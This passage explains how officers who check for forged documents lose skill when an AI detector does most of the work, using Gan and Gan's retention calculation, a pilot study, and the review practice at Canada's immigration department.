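Retraining takes time, so officers who only just meet the 70% target may fall below it before new training takes effect. In the simplest version of Gan and Gan's calculation, skill shrinks by 10% each month and new training first helps at the start of the fifth month. Skill has to last through three monthly losses, so officers must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill the target requires. With the model's other numbers, they would need to find 81% of forgeries on the day the AI fails. This estimate is probably too high, because officers who check files by hand during a failure are also practising. The 10% rate is also unsuitable for real planning, so an office would have to measure its own rate of loss by testing the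 same officers repeatedly, beginning before the AI is introduced.

Long-serving officers shouldn't be exempt. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did.

Officers at Canada's immigration department still get regular practice because they fully review a percentage of the visitor-visa applications that the department's automated system would approve for eligibility, and they assess all the more complex applications themselves. But the reviews are meant to test the system. To test the officers as well, the department would need to include files with known answers and keep each officer's results from year to year.
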